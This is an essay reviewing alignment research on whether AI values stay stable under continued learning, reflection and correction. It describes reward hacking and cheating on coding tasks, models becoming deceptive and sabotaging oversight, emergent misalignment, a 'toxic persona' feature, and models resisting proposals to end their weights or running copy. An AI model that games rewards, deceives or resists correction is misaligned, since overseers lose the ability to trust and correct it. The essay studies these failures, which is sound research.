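In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes presents the choice as two related dilemmas. The "visceral reaction updating dilemma" concerns an AI's immediate sense that something is good or bad. Suppose an AI learns its reactions from examples that a labelling system has marked as honest or dishonest. If it keeps learning from new labels, some new technology will eventually produce cases where the labels don't match what the developers meant, and the AI will learn the mismatch. If it stops learning from labels, it still learns about the world, and its old reactions gradually lose their original meaning.

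The "value drift dilemma" is whether to lock in an AI's values, such as the belief that torture is bad. Locking values in prevents moral growth, and a fixed rule may fail in new conditions. For example, a ban on torture that covered only human bodies would permit torturing a mind that runs on a computer. But if developers lock nothing in, they can't predict what the AI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding.

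A commenter on the 2025 essay remarks that, by ancient Egyptian standards, people today must be very bad at worshipping Ra. If the Egyptians could have permanently fixed their values in a powerful AI, it might still be making us worship him. We would call that a disaster, but the commenter admits that we would say so whether or not the Egyptians were right.

Byrnes finds all of these options hard to accept. He describes rejecting one plan because of one side of a dilemma, switching to another, rejecting that because of the other side, and ending up where he started.

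His 2025 terms suggest that a moderate amount of sculpting might be safe. Another commenter doubts this, because an AI can have both problems at once. Engineers often stop training a network early so that it learns the main pattern in its data but not the noise. Byrnes doesn't expect this to work for desires, because the AI may learn the wrong ones first. If seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, stopping early would preserve only the desire to seem honest. Years later, the same AI might have to decide what counts as misleading someone whose memories it can edit, with no new updates to guide it.

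### Why a pause doesn't produce kindness

In 2025, Byrnes thought that pausing some updates might partly explain human kindness. He imagines an all-powerful being called Omega offering him a series of deals. On the first day, he can prevent 100,000 people from catching HIV by putting a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye, and he accepts. By the tenth day, he can get his spouse a small bubble tea by letting Omega vaporise a planet of billions of happy aliens. He refuses, even though nobody would ever find out.

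An AI in training may get repeated chances to break rules unseen. If its reward depends only on what its trainers can observe, each rewarding, undetected breach makes the next one more attractive. People mostly don't learn to betray absent friends in this way. Byrnes's explanation was that the brain learns to recognise fellow creatures when people are physically present and pauses that learning when they are not. A person can then feel compassion for someone far away without gradually unlearning it.

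In 2026, Byrnes wrote that he had overstated the connection between pausing updates and being kind. A pause by itself produces things like phobias and risk aversion. If just thinking about a spider causes panic, the panic reinforces itself, and thousands of encounters with harmless spiders may not correct it. Similarly, an AI with a fixed fear of getting caught would be cautious without caring about anyone, and Byrnes expects it would wait until it had a really good plan for defeating us.

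Sympathy Reward makes him refuse Omega's last offer. Developers who leave it out of an AI, or get it wrong, can't compensate by choosing when to pause.

### Choosing by a flawed score

A simple calculation shows when errors in a reward become dangerous. An agent looks at a number of options and picks the one with the highest score, where

score = true value + error

Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because they vary equally, each accounts on average for half of a score. The best-scoring of 100 options has a score of about 3.5 and an expected true value of about 1.8. With 10,000 options, the figures are about 5.4 and 2.7. The winner's score overstates its true value, but searching more options still finds better ones.

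The result changes if extreme errors are more common. The Cauchy distribution resembles a bell curve in the middle but has much heavier tails. About one Cauchy error in 32 is above 10, whereas a normally distributed error that large practically never occurs. If the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, the best-scoring of *n* options has an expected true value of about 2π/*n* when *n* is large.

| Errors | Options searched | Typical score of the winner | Its expected true value |
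|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Normal | 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Cauchy | 100 | 46 | 0.06 |
| Cauchy | 10,000 | 4,600 | 0.0006 |

With Cauchy errors, the winner nearly always wins because of its error, so its score is almost useless for estimating its true value. An expected value of zero means the agent does no better than picking an option at random. Capping the scores at 5 helps a little. About 650 of the 10,000 options then tie for first place, and their average true value is about 0.2.

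When tired raters misjudge some answers slightly, their errors are like draws from a normal distribution, and an AI could keep learning from their ratings and still improve. Kidnapping a rater's family is more like an extreme draw from a Cauchy distribution, because it earns a very high score whatever the quality of the AI's work. A weak AI may never think of such a plan, but a more capable one considers more plans, so a reward that worked well for years can fail when the AI gets smarter.

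Stopping the updates helps if it happens before the AI has learned to favour such plans, but it doesn't remove every error. The AI's half-finished desires still differ from what its developers wanted, and a capable planner can find options that satisfy those desires but are good for nobody. The calculation also assumes that options come up at random and that nobody fixes the faults they notice. Real developers would fix many faults if the AI let them.

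According to Byrnes, one advantage of over-sculpting is that people can inspect the reward function in advance and ask which strategies it would favour. Under-sculpted desires are harder to predict because they depend on what the AI learned first, and perhaps even on the random seed used in training.

### When a value loses its object

Fixing an AI's values doesn't protect them from ontological shifts. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc suggests a way for an agent to repair its goals after such a shift. For simple models of the world with a limited number of states, the agent matches new states to old ones so that they behave as similarly as possible, then carries over the scores it gave the old states. For example, a robot that wants to reach the right-hand end of a corridor can still easily identify that end after learning that the corridor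 has five sections instead of four.

Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) describes a harder case. A robot collects spare change around its owner's house until a prankster replaces its everyday model of the world with one based on particle physics. The new model contains no coins, so the robot crashes. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* quotes Dai's view that losing faith in God is a mild change by comparison, because the believer's world still contains herself, other people and ordinary matter. If he is right, the fact that someone still cares about her neighbours after losing her faith does not show that human values would survive a more severe change.

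"Care for persons" could become a very unclear value if people learn to copy minds. Until now, each person has had one body, one stream of experience and one life story, so an AI could learn to care about persons without learning which of these makes someone a person. Suppose Ana makes 1,000 software copies of herself on Monday to finish a project. By Friday the copies have had different conversations and made different friends, and some of them don't want her to switch them off.

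If the AI counts every running mind as a person, switching off the copies kills 1,000 people. It can also easily help persons by copying the happiest one as often as its computers allow. If it counts life stories, new copies add no people, and it has to decide how many days of separate experience make a copy a new person. If it counts bodies, none of the copies matter, even if all of them are suffering.

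Merging minds is just as hard. Suppose two old friends ask the AI to combine them into one mind with both sets of memories. An AI that must never reduce the number of persons would refuse, even though both friends want it. If it only had to preserve everyone's memories, it might merge a billion people to save electricity.

De Blanc's method doesn't settle these cases. A world with 1,000 copies of Ana behaves in some ways like a world with 1,000 people and in others like a world with one person who does many things. Someone has to decide which similarities matter, and the AI's earlier training never required it to distinguish them.

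Byrnes isn't sure what an AI would do when the features it groups under one concept no longer occur together. It might settle on a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also form new concepts that have no value attached at first, and so become indifferent to the people it used to care about.

He thinks we tend to underestimate the problem because of how we use phrases such as "human flourishing". When someone describes a strange future and asks whether it counts as flourishing, we imagine it from several angles and notice whether it seems good. The phrase appears to work in any situation because we judge each one by our own reactions. An AI that had learned the phrase as a pattern, without anything like human social instincts, wouldn't have those reactions to consult.

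A commenter answers that Claude, Anthropic's language model, already reasons about unfamiliar cases with moral intuitions that it got from somewhere. Byrnes argues in his essay that science-fiction cases aren't really new to such models, because the internet is full of stories about them and people's reactions. But in his reply he said he might have been thinking about this part of the argument wrongly, and he left the matter unsettled there.

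Developers could try to avoid vague concepts, but Byrnes says he knows of no goal that would stay clear in every future an AI could create, be safe for it to pursue single-mindedly, and help protect people from other dangerous AIs. Wanting only diamonds comes close to meeting the first condition but fails the other two.

Researchers disagree about how bad the results would be. Some expect extinction. Others expect the AI to go wrong gradually, or to produce a future that is good but much worse than it could have been. Byrnes leans towards the worse outcomes but calls this a "vibe" without much of a crisp argument behind it.

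### Drift in small steps

Values can also change without any new technology or sudden insight. *Shard Theory* describes a hypothetical student with an offer from a top law school that leads to highly paid corporate work. She worries that going there would strengthen a selfish streak she dislikes, so she turns it down, even though the money would help with her other goals. She is able to protect her present values because she sees the risk before she enrolls.

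But suppose she goes, planning to represent poor families afterwards. She spends a summer at a corporate firm because she has debts, then joins it for two years for the good training. She buys a flat she can afford only on that salary. At 45, she is defending a company against the kind of family she once planned to represent. Each decision was reasonable, and she never decided to care less about poor people.

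Her story is an illustration, and real law students may not follow it. *Professional Identity Formation*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, describes John Bliss's five-year study of students at an elite school. His results contradict the common story that students start law school set on public-interest work and then become set on corporate law. In his own article, Bliss reports that interviews with law firms strongly shaped the students' sense of who they were becoming, and that as they went through the interviews, students retold the story of how they had come to the profession.

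That retelling would make it hard for an agent to notice its own drift. Someone who adjusts her account of the past to fit her present plans will look back and see a consistent life. An AI that compared itself with a saved copy could see that its values had changed, but not whether the change was a mistake or moral growth that locking in its values would have prevented.

Seth Herd uses the term "alignment stability problem" for the difficulty of keeping a learning AI aligned over the long run. He thinks Alex Turner makes a strong case that an agent will protect its dominant values from being displaced. But in his view, Turner's argument doesn't show that a system with several goals will keep the balance between them, and it doesn't address slow, subtle drift over years of learning.

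A minor value could disappear through a series of small changes. For example, an assistant might start by giving a weight of 90% to caring about its users and 10% to being candid with them. Users are a little more pleased when it leaves out bad news, so each week candour loses 2% of its remaining weight to care. After 100 weeks, candour has a weight of 1.3% and care has 98.7%, and the assistant tells a man with a serious illness that he is probably fine. Neither weight ever shifts by more than 0.2 percentage points in a week, and any test of the dominant value would show it getting stronger.

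### How far the replies go

Byrnes points out that human society would face both dilemmas even if nobody could ever build AGI. People keep learning what to like and dislike, and they don't lock in their morals. A plan for AI therefore can't be hopeless just because it has one of these drawbacks. If he has to choose, he mostly favours continuing the updates and leaving an AI's values open to change, as people do with their own.

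That is a good reason not to demand a perfect plan, but it doesn't show that the human way ends well. The pessimist in his dialogue thinks that people, too, may eventually drift towards something like forced bliss. We also change our values among billions of others who change at different speeds and can object. A single powerful AI would have no such peers, and it would search far more options than any person does. If its reward has heavy-tailed errors, continuing to update its values is more dangerous than fixing them.

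Byrnes also expects a foresighted AI to protect the values that are important to it. People do this when they refuse to try cigarettes because they fear they would come to want them, which he calls "deliberate incomplete exploration". An AI could avoid experiences that would change its desires, or alter its own learning rate. This is the goal preservation argument again, and it applies best to changes the agent can foresee, like the student's law school offer.

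Relying on an agent to protect its own values works less well for desires about the present moment. A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes someone whose quickest way to work goes through a passage that smells terrible. She would happily wear a mask, because she wants to avoid the smell today and doesn't mind losing her reaction to it. If an AI's discomfort with lying worked the same way, it wouldn't object to a plan that switched the discomfort off.

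Foresight also can't save a value that fades before the AI is clever enough to protect it. And the AI can't use foresight to work out which way of counting Ana's copies would preserve its care for persons, because its earlier values don't specify how to count them.

Some of the decisions can wait if Byrnes's adviser starts work before anyone builds radical new technology, because it doesn't yet have to manage a world of copied minds. He says this delays only part of the problem, since rigorous thinking about philosophy can change an AI's concepts even while the world stays the same. For example, an adviser asked to plan for copied minds would have to think about what a person is. Dale and Saad suggest that evolutionary debunking may be only one of several kinds of philosophical argument that could drastically change an AI's values.

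Herd would postpone more of the problem. He now expects people to build AIs that follow instructions first, and to leave the stability of an AI's own values until a superintelligent AI can help. People could then correct slow drift as long as they noticed it and the AI kept obeying. He adds that this creates another severe problem, because competing people would each control an AI that could improve itself.

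## What experiments on trained models show

Herd's plan works only if people can keep correcting an AI. The sceptic's fourth premise is that such corrections don't reliably last, because later learning and reflection change the values again. Researchers can test parts of this premise on existing networks. They train a network further, edit it, or alter its internal activity as it runs, then check whether the new behaviour survives more training, a long conversation or a chance to reconsider.

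### A maze-solving network

Turner's evidence for context-dependent shards comes from a project he supervised. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that another team had trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

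The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point. They predicted the network's choice from three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, and were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Cheese that was close in a straight line attracted the network more, even after they allowed for the number of steps to reach it. That looks like a shard activated by the sight of nearby cheese. The network also seems to have learned both the intended value and an unintended one. This supports Turner against Soares on one point, since Turner had asked why an unintended value would replace the intended one rather than form alongside it.

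About halfway through the network, 11 of its 128 channels (grids of numbers) tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% if the cheese was in the same place. When they set one of the 32,768 numbers in that layer to 5.5, the network often headed for the corresponding spot and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for spots far from the route to the top-right corner, and moving the actual cheese worked better than any of the edits.

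These edits worked only while the researchers applied them. They left what the network had learned unchanged, so without them it would go back to its old mixture of seeking the cheese and seeking the corner. The network had finished training, so no further learning could undo an edit, and it had no way to reason about the edit or resist it. The study shows that people can partly redirect a small agent by editing its internal activity, but it doesn't test whether a new goal would last.

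### Narrow training with broad effects

Further training changes what a network has learned, sometimes much more widely than intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which means they gave the finished model some extra training on a small set of examples. The examples were computer code with deliberate security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect now known as emergent misalignment.

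In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance, and tested it with 44 questions that might bring out bad behaviour. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect.

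Wang and colleagues also tested whether earlier safety training protected the model. They trained a version of GPT-4o without safety training on the same bad advice, and the two versions ended up about equally misaligned. But when they used reinforcement learning to reward another model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, the version with safety training became substantially less misaligned than the version without it. They suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers. Turner made a similar point when he said that training can't reinforce an exploit the agent never tries.

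Most of these datasets are artificial, since few companies would deliberately train an assistant to give dangerous advice. In a more realistic test, models learned to cheat on real coding tasks. They became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage human oversight, though they didn't become broadly misaligned.

To explain the effect, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that strongly controlled misalignment and named the most powerful one the "toxic persona". Increasing its activity made the normal model malicious, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. By increasing individual features, they produced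 misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously well-behaved models. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

A simple version of shard theory would predict that training a model on bad car advice produces only a habit of giving bad car advice. A shard theorist could reply that the model had already learned the villain character from web text, and that fine-tuning just made it active in more situations. Either way, a language model's values seem to be linked, so training that targets one of them can change many others. A developer could benefit from this if training a few good habits in a model improved its whole character.

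*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning varies from question to question. A model's internal activity on a question before the fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. This is a small step towards the forecasts shard theory would need, though it predicts the effect of one kind of fine-tuning rather than a model's whole training.

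### Undoing the damage

Misaligned models can seem to recover easily. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, this time using harmless examples. The misalignment was gone after 200 examples. Harmless data unrelated to alignment also worked. An optimist might take this as evidence of a basin of attraction, in which a model that has left its usual character needs only a slight push to return.

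*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the good character is a basin, which should be harder to leave than to re-enter. Its experiments also seemed to show almost immediate recovery at first, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could push the models back and forth between misalignment and alignment. The misalignment also depended on seemingly minor details of the training data, so it may partly have come from them rather than from a deep change in the model. This makes the original finding weaker evidence for the sceptic as well.

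Some corrective training reduces misalignment from one source but not from another. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model that researchers had misaligned with three different datasets. Training in one narrow skill reduced the misalignment from the two datasets that had weakened that skill, but had no effect on misalignment from the third, a dataset of bad medical advice that had improved it. Training in self-recognition, which all three datasets had weakened, did reduce the medical misalignment. The proposed explanation is that such training realigns a model only when it restores an ability the harmful training had damaged.

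A correction can also fix the value it targets but leave others broken. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers misaligned Llama-3.3-70B by fine-tuning it on risky financial data. They then tried two versions of a method that steers the model towards honesty by altering its internal activity, using a pattern taken from the original model.

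| | Original model | After fine-tuning | Steered (first version) | Steered (second version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 0% | 40.7% | 24.2% | 20.8% |
| Mean alignment score | 98.7 | 45.2 | 60.9 | 60.6 |
| Score on an honesty test | 56.3% | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

The steered model did better on the honesty test than the original model did before the damage, but steering prevented only 40% to 50% of the misaligned answers and recovered less than a third of the lost alignment score. Testing only honesty would have missed the remaining misalignment. As with the maze edits, the effect lasts only while the steering is applied.

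### Character in long conversations

A language model can behave differently without new training, because everything earlier in a conversation affects what it writes next. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes conversations in which models drift away from their usual helpful character. Some users cause this deliberately, either with a single trick prompt or by pushing the model a little further each time. Sometimes the subject of the conversation causes the drift without anyone intending it, and the model ends up supporting a user's delusions, isolation or suicidal thoughts.

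The researchers tracked this drift along a direction in the network's activity that they call the Assistant Axis. They then replayed the conversations while limiting how far the activity could move along this axis, which reduced the harmful behaviour. But the replays used the same user messages, and a real person who got better answers would have written something different.

Drift can also be regular. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), each model holds long conversations with itself. Different models' conversations start from the same opening but gradually separate, and each model's conversations tend to end in their own region. The pattern held when researchers replaced a debate between a supporter and an opponent with neutral discussion. If values behave like this, an AI's values could start out unstable and still settle, though not necessarily inside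 the aligned region. However, the study looks at where conversations end up, which could reflect a model's style or the topics it tends to raise as much as its values.

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) measures values more directly, in personas, which are simulated people played by language models. The researchers gave each persona a set of values and let the personas talk to one another. They compared each persona's values in its first two conversations with its values over the whole history. By a strict standard, 1.9% of the personas played by GPT-4o drifted, as did 6.4% of those played by a smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B.

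These rates are low for one history, but an AI might go through many. If each history had an independent 1.9% chance of causing drift, the chance of drifting at least once in 100 histories would be about 85%. The real figure could be much lower if a few unstable personas account for most of the drift.

Even with low drift rates, the population's values ended up different from the ones the researchers had assigned. Many personas with moderate values moved towards "Traditional/Survival" values. A comparison that starts with the first conversations can't detect a value that was already wrong by then. Developers could miss a wrong value in the same way if they checked only whether an AI's behaviour had changed since its first day of work.

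Those values were roles the models had been told to play. Values from training can be harder to shift, as *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found with agents that write software. The researchers gave the agents standing instructions to favour one value over another, such as efficiency over security, and recorded which instructions the agents broke over time. Agents were much more likely to break an instruction that opposed strongly held values, such as security and privacy, than one that supported them.

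This is evidence that some trained values persist under pressure, but it also partly supports the sceptic, because a value that training got wrong may gradually override an instruction meant to correct it. The drift in this study happened to favour security and privacy, which most people would want an agent to protect. An agent trained to have a strong preference for pleasing users might abandon an instruction to be candid in the same way.

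### What later training leaves in place

An instruction only changes what a model reads, so a correction made through training might last longer. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the values of four Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. They repeatedly asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, including whether to stop immigration. They used GPT-4o to rate how far each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

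Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. This stage changed the models' values quickly. When one small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of taking a neutral position on immigration rose by 0.38 and was near its peak after 9% of the training. Training the same model on a different dataset, Alpaca, made it more supportive of immigration instead. Both datasets are normally used to teach models to follow instructions, so developers could change a model's political views without meaning to.

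The next stage is preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it usually changes values little, but some of the changes they report for one popular dataset are not so small. The table gives the change in the probability of a supportive answer under three training methods.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
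| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

A rise of 0.27 is hard to call minimal when 0.38 counts as a large effect in the first stage, but most of the changes are fairly small. Bhatia and colleagues think this is because the two answers in a typical pair differ in style, such as tone or length, but express nearly the same values.

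Researchers made a dataset of paired answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. Using DPO to favour the supportive answers raised the small Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53. Favouring the opposing answers, which had been rare after the first stage of training, moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. PPO changed very little in either direction because it penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, and weakening that penalty allowed larger changes.

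The DPO result gives Turner some support, since a value with an early lead was easier to strengthen than to reverse. But values often survived later training only because the later data didn't conflict with them. An AI's kindness could persist through years of training on mathematics and then change quickly once its work began to reward unkindness. Views on immigration are also very different from the care for people that alignment requires.

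In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tested how well a trained character resists pressure. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a loving one, a sarcastic one and a malicious one. They then trained three models, each with fewer than 10 billion parameters, to imitate another model playing each character. The trained models then wrote about their own values and held conversations with themselves, and the researchers trained them further on 12,000 of the resulting texts.

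To test whether the characters were more than an act, the researchers told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. A classifier then tried to identify the character from the answer. On average, it did better with the trained models than with models whose character came from a written instruction or from steering. In another test, the original model wrote the first answer in its ordinary voice, and the trained model continued after the prompt "tell me more". The classifier's scores, where 1 means perfect identification, were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95 for the fully trained models, and 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84 for the versions that had learned only by imitation.

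Writing about their own characters seems to have made the models' characters more robust. This is a little like the suggestion that developers could train Turner's robot to reflect and conclude that it wants diamonds. But these models already had their characters when they wrote about them, and nobody asked them to look for conflicts in their values. The scores also average over all 11 characters, including the malicious one, so the method could strengthen bad values as well as good ones. The tests used only prompts, so they don't show how the characters would hold up under further training.

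The most ambitious study of corrections, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), also did not test its fixes against later training. It used AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to invent ways to fix ten faults, including deception, flattery and power-seeking, in other models, most of them small. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They retrained the faulty model for about half an hour at a time and checked its scores after each attempt.

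The agents reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. They also almost always carried over to longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents worked towards only one test, the fix didn't generalise. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 corrected an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 using about 2,400 examples. The corrected model scored 65% on the study's measure of alignment, compared with 72% for the released model.

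These results are good evidence that developers can correct known faults with little effort, at least where a reliable test exists. But Chen and colleagues say they did not test whether the improvements last after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The fourth premise implies that they often won't. If a company trained a model not to flatter people and then trained it for months on customer ratings, it might learn to flatter again.

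### Do the preferences fit together?

All these tests assume that a model's answers reveal something stable enough to call a value. *Utility Engineering* (2025) supports that assumption. It tested whether a single utility function, which gives each outcome a score, could account for a model's choices between many outcomes. No such function fits exactly if the preferences form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The paper found that more capable models had more coherent preferences. In the card-game test by Lucassen and colleagues, GPT-4 likewise had fewer cycles than an older model.

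Sceptics of these findings point out that a model's coherent answers to one type of question may not match its answers to another. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) proposes comparing the values in a model's short answers and long arguments. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models: When Reasoning Fails to Align Values and Actions* (2026) asks a model which of Schwartz's ten values it would encourage in a given situation, then has it advise a user with and without reasoning first. Maiya and colleagues avoided asking models to describe themselves because earlier research had found that such descriptions only weakly matched the character people see in a model's behaviour.

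Suppose a model always ranks honesty above comfort in multiple-choice questions but always ranks comfort first when it writes to a grieving widow. A utility function could fit either set of choices perfectly, but the two sets imply opposite priorities. That would fit Pope's view that an agent has a range of values. Human judgements also shift with wording, as the experiments on philosophers showed, so this instability doesn't prove that a model has no values. But a difference between two test results may come from the questions rather than from a change in the model.

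In *Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment*, the philosopher Millière (2025) argues that current training gives language models shallow habits of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, but no real capacity to notice when these norms conflict and reason about what to do. Attackers exploit the conflicts, for example by presenting a harmful request as a chance to be helpful. He thinks newer models trained to reason haven't solved this. If he is right, current models may keep their values partly because they hardly reflect on them, and their stability is weak evidence about agents that do reflect.

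### When a model can change itself

Two recent studies come closer to testing reflection. The first, *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), is about which parts of itself a model will protect. Researchers trained versions of five models, each to identify with one thing: its weights (the numbers that make up the network), a single running copy, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The training texts described what the model was but never showed it wanting or doing anything.

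Each version then became more likely to reject a proposal that would end the thing it identified with. The rise was 52 percentage points for the running copy, 45 for the weights, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and only 8 for the goal. In 14 of 20 comparisons, the models objected less often to losing something they didn't identify with, so they hadn't become more resistant to change in general.

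Turner expects agents to protect what they value, and these results suggest that what a language model protects also depends on how it describes itself. Developers might be able to make a model more willing to accept corrections by changing how it describes itself. But the rise for goals was the smallest, so the study gives little reason to rely on a model's self-description to protect a good goal.

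In the second study, *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models an empty system prompt (the standing text that tells a model how to behave) and the tools to rewrite it. Each model could draft a new version, test it in conversations, adopt it and start again, or declare itself finished. In some of the 54 runs the model had no assigned goal, in some it had to make itself happier, and in others it had to make itself better in whatever sense it chose.

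Both Claude models declared themselves finished in all nine of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.5 usually did so within three rounds. GPT-4o stopped in only one of its nine runs, and Stroganov extended another to 101 rounds. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six models, and these stated values persisted through the longest run, although the wording kept changing.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to letting a model reflect and then measuring its values again, and the result is mildly encouraging. But the models changed only their prompts. The same network wrote the first version and the hundredth, so it could keep putting the same values into them. An agent whose reflection changed its network might not preserve its values this way.

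Stroganov acknowledges that the study measures what the prompts say, not what the models do. A model could come to interpret honesty as never saying anything upsetting, and its prompt would still contain the word "honesty". A model that stopped after three rounds may also not have checked thoroughly for problems. Only testing its decisions could tell these possibilities apart.

### How far these tests are from the theories

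Most of these experiments test whether a value survives more training, a different prompt or a longer conversation. Few test reflection, and none follows an agent that reflects for months, changes its own network and then has to act on the result. The narrow-training studies partly support the fourth premise, because they show that later training can overturn earlier corrections. But they mostly used training designed to cause harm, and the closest to ordinary work were the coding tasks on which models learned to cheat.

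Language models also differ from the agents that Turner and Byrnes describe. They learn most of their concepts from human writing before anyone rewards them. Their weights usually stay fixed during use, whereas Byrnes's brain-like AGI would keep learning. None of the networks in these studies has anything like Sympathy Reward or Approval Reward, so the results can't show whether innate drives would keep restoring good values. The maze network is closer to shard theory because it learned its goals through reinforcement, but it couldn't think about those goals.

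Researchers could run a more relevant test with today's models by training one to care about its users, then making two sets of copies. One set would spend weeks on hard questions about that care, such as the dementia case, and learn from its own conclusions. The other would spend the same time on ordinary work. The researchers would then give both sets decisions chosen before the training began, and could repeat the comparison after further reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks.

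The researchers could also look for beliefs that would change how a model applies its values. Suppose someone convinced it that the people talking to it were impostors holding the real users captive. The model might harm these people while still caring about its users as much as before, and a questionnaire about its values would show no change.
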